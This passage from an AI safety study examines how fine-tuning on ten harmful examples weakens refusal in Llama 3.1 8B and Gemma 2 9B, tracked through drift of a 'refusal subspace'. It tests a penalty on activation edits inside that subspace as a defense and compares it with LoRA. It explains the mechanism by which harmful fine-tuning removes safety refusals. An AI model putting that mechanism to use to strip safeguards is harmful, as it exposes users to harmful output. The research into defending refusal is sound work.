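During fine-tuning, harmful prompts activated the original subspace less and less, and the drift increased. A growing share of each update lay inside the subspace, and the attack success rate rose. Some of the drift may be search error, since two searches of an unchanged model could return different cones, but error alone would not explain a steady increase. These measures also ignore the signs of the coefficients, so they track the subspace but don't show whether an activation has left the cone.

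To test whether preserving the subspace protects refusal, the team froze the model's weights and trained small edits to its activations, with a penalty on any part of an edit that lay inside the subspace:

L = L(task) + λ |P(x′ − x)|², averaged over the edited tokens

P projects a vector onto the refusal subspace, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on the ten harmful examples with this penalty left attack success rates on three benchmarks at 1% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B and 1% to 3% in Gemma 2 9B. With LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, the rates were 68% to 75%. Edits without the penalty also weakened Llama's refusals quickly, so freezing the weights was not enough to preserve refusal.

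These rates overstate the protection because they appear to count only whether the model refused. When the researchers scored the harmfulness of the replies, 21% to 35% still received the highest score, compared with 66% to 69% after LoRA. The models trained with the penalty also scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower than the LoRA models on general tasks.

These results suggest that the subspace contains much of what fine-tuning changes when it weakens refusal. The penalty leaves every other direction free, so it should have made little difference if the ten examples could have disabled refusal just as easily through those directions. A control that penalizes a random subspace of the same size would show whether the protection depends on the refusal directions or on restricting the edits in general.
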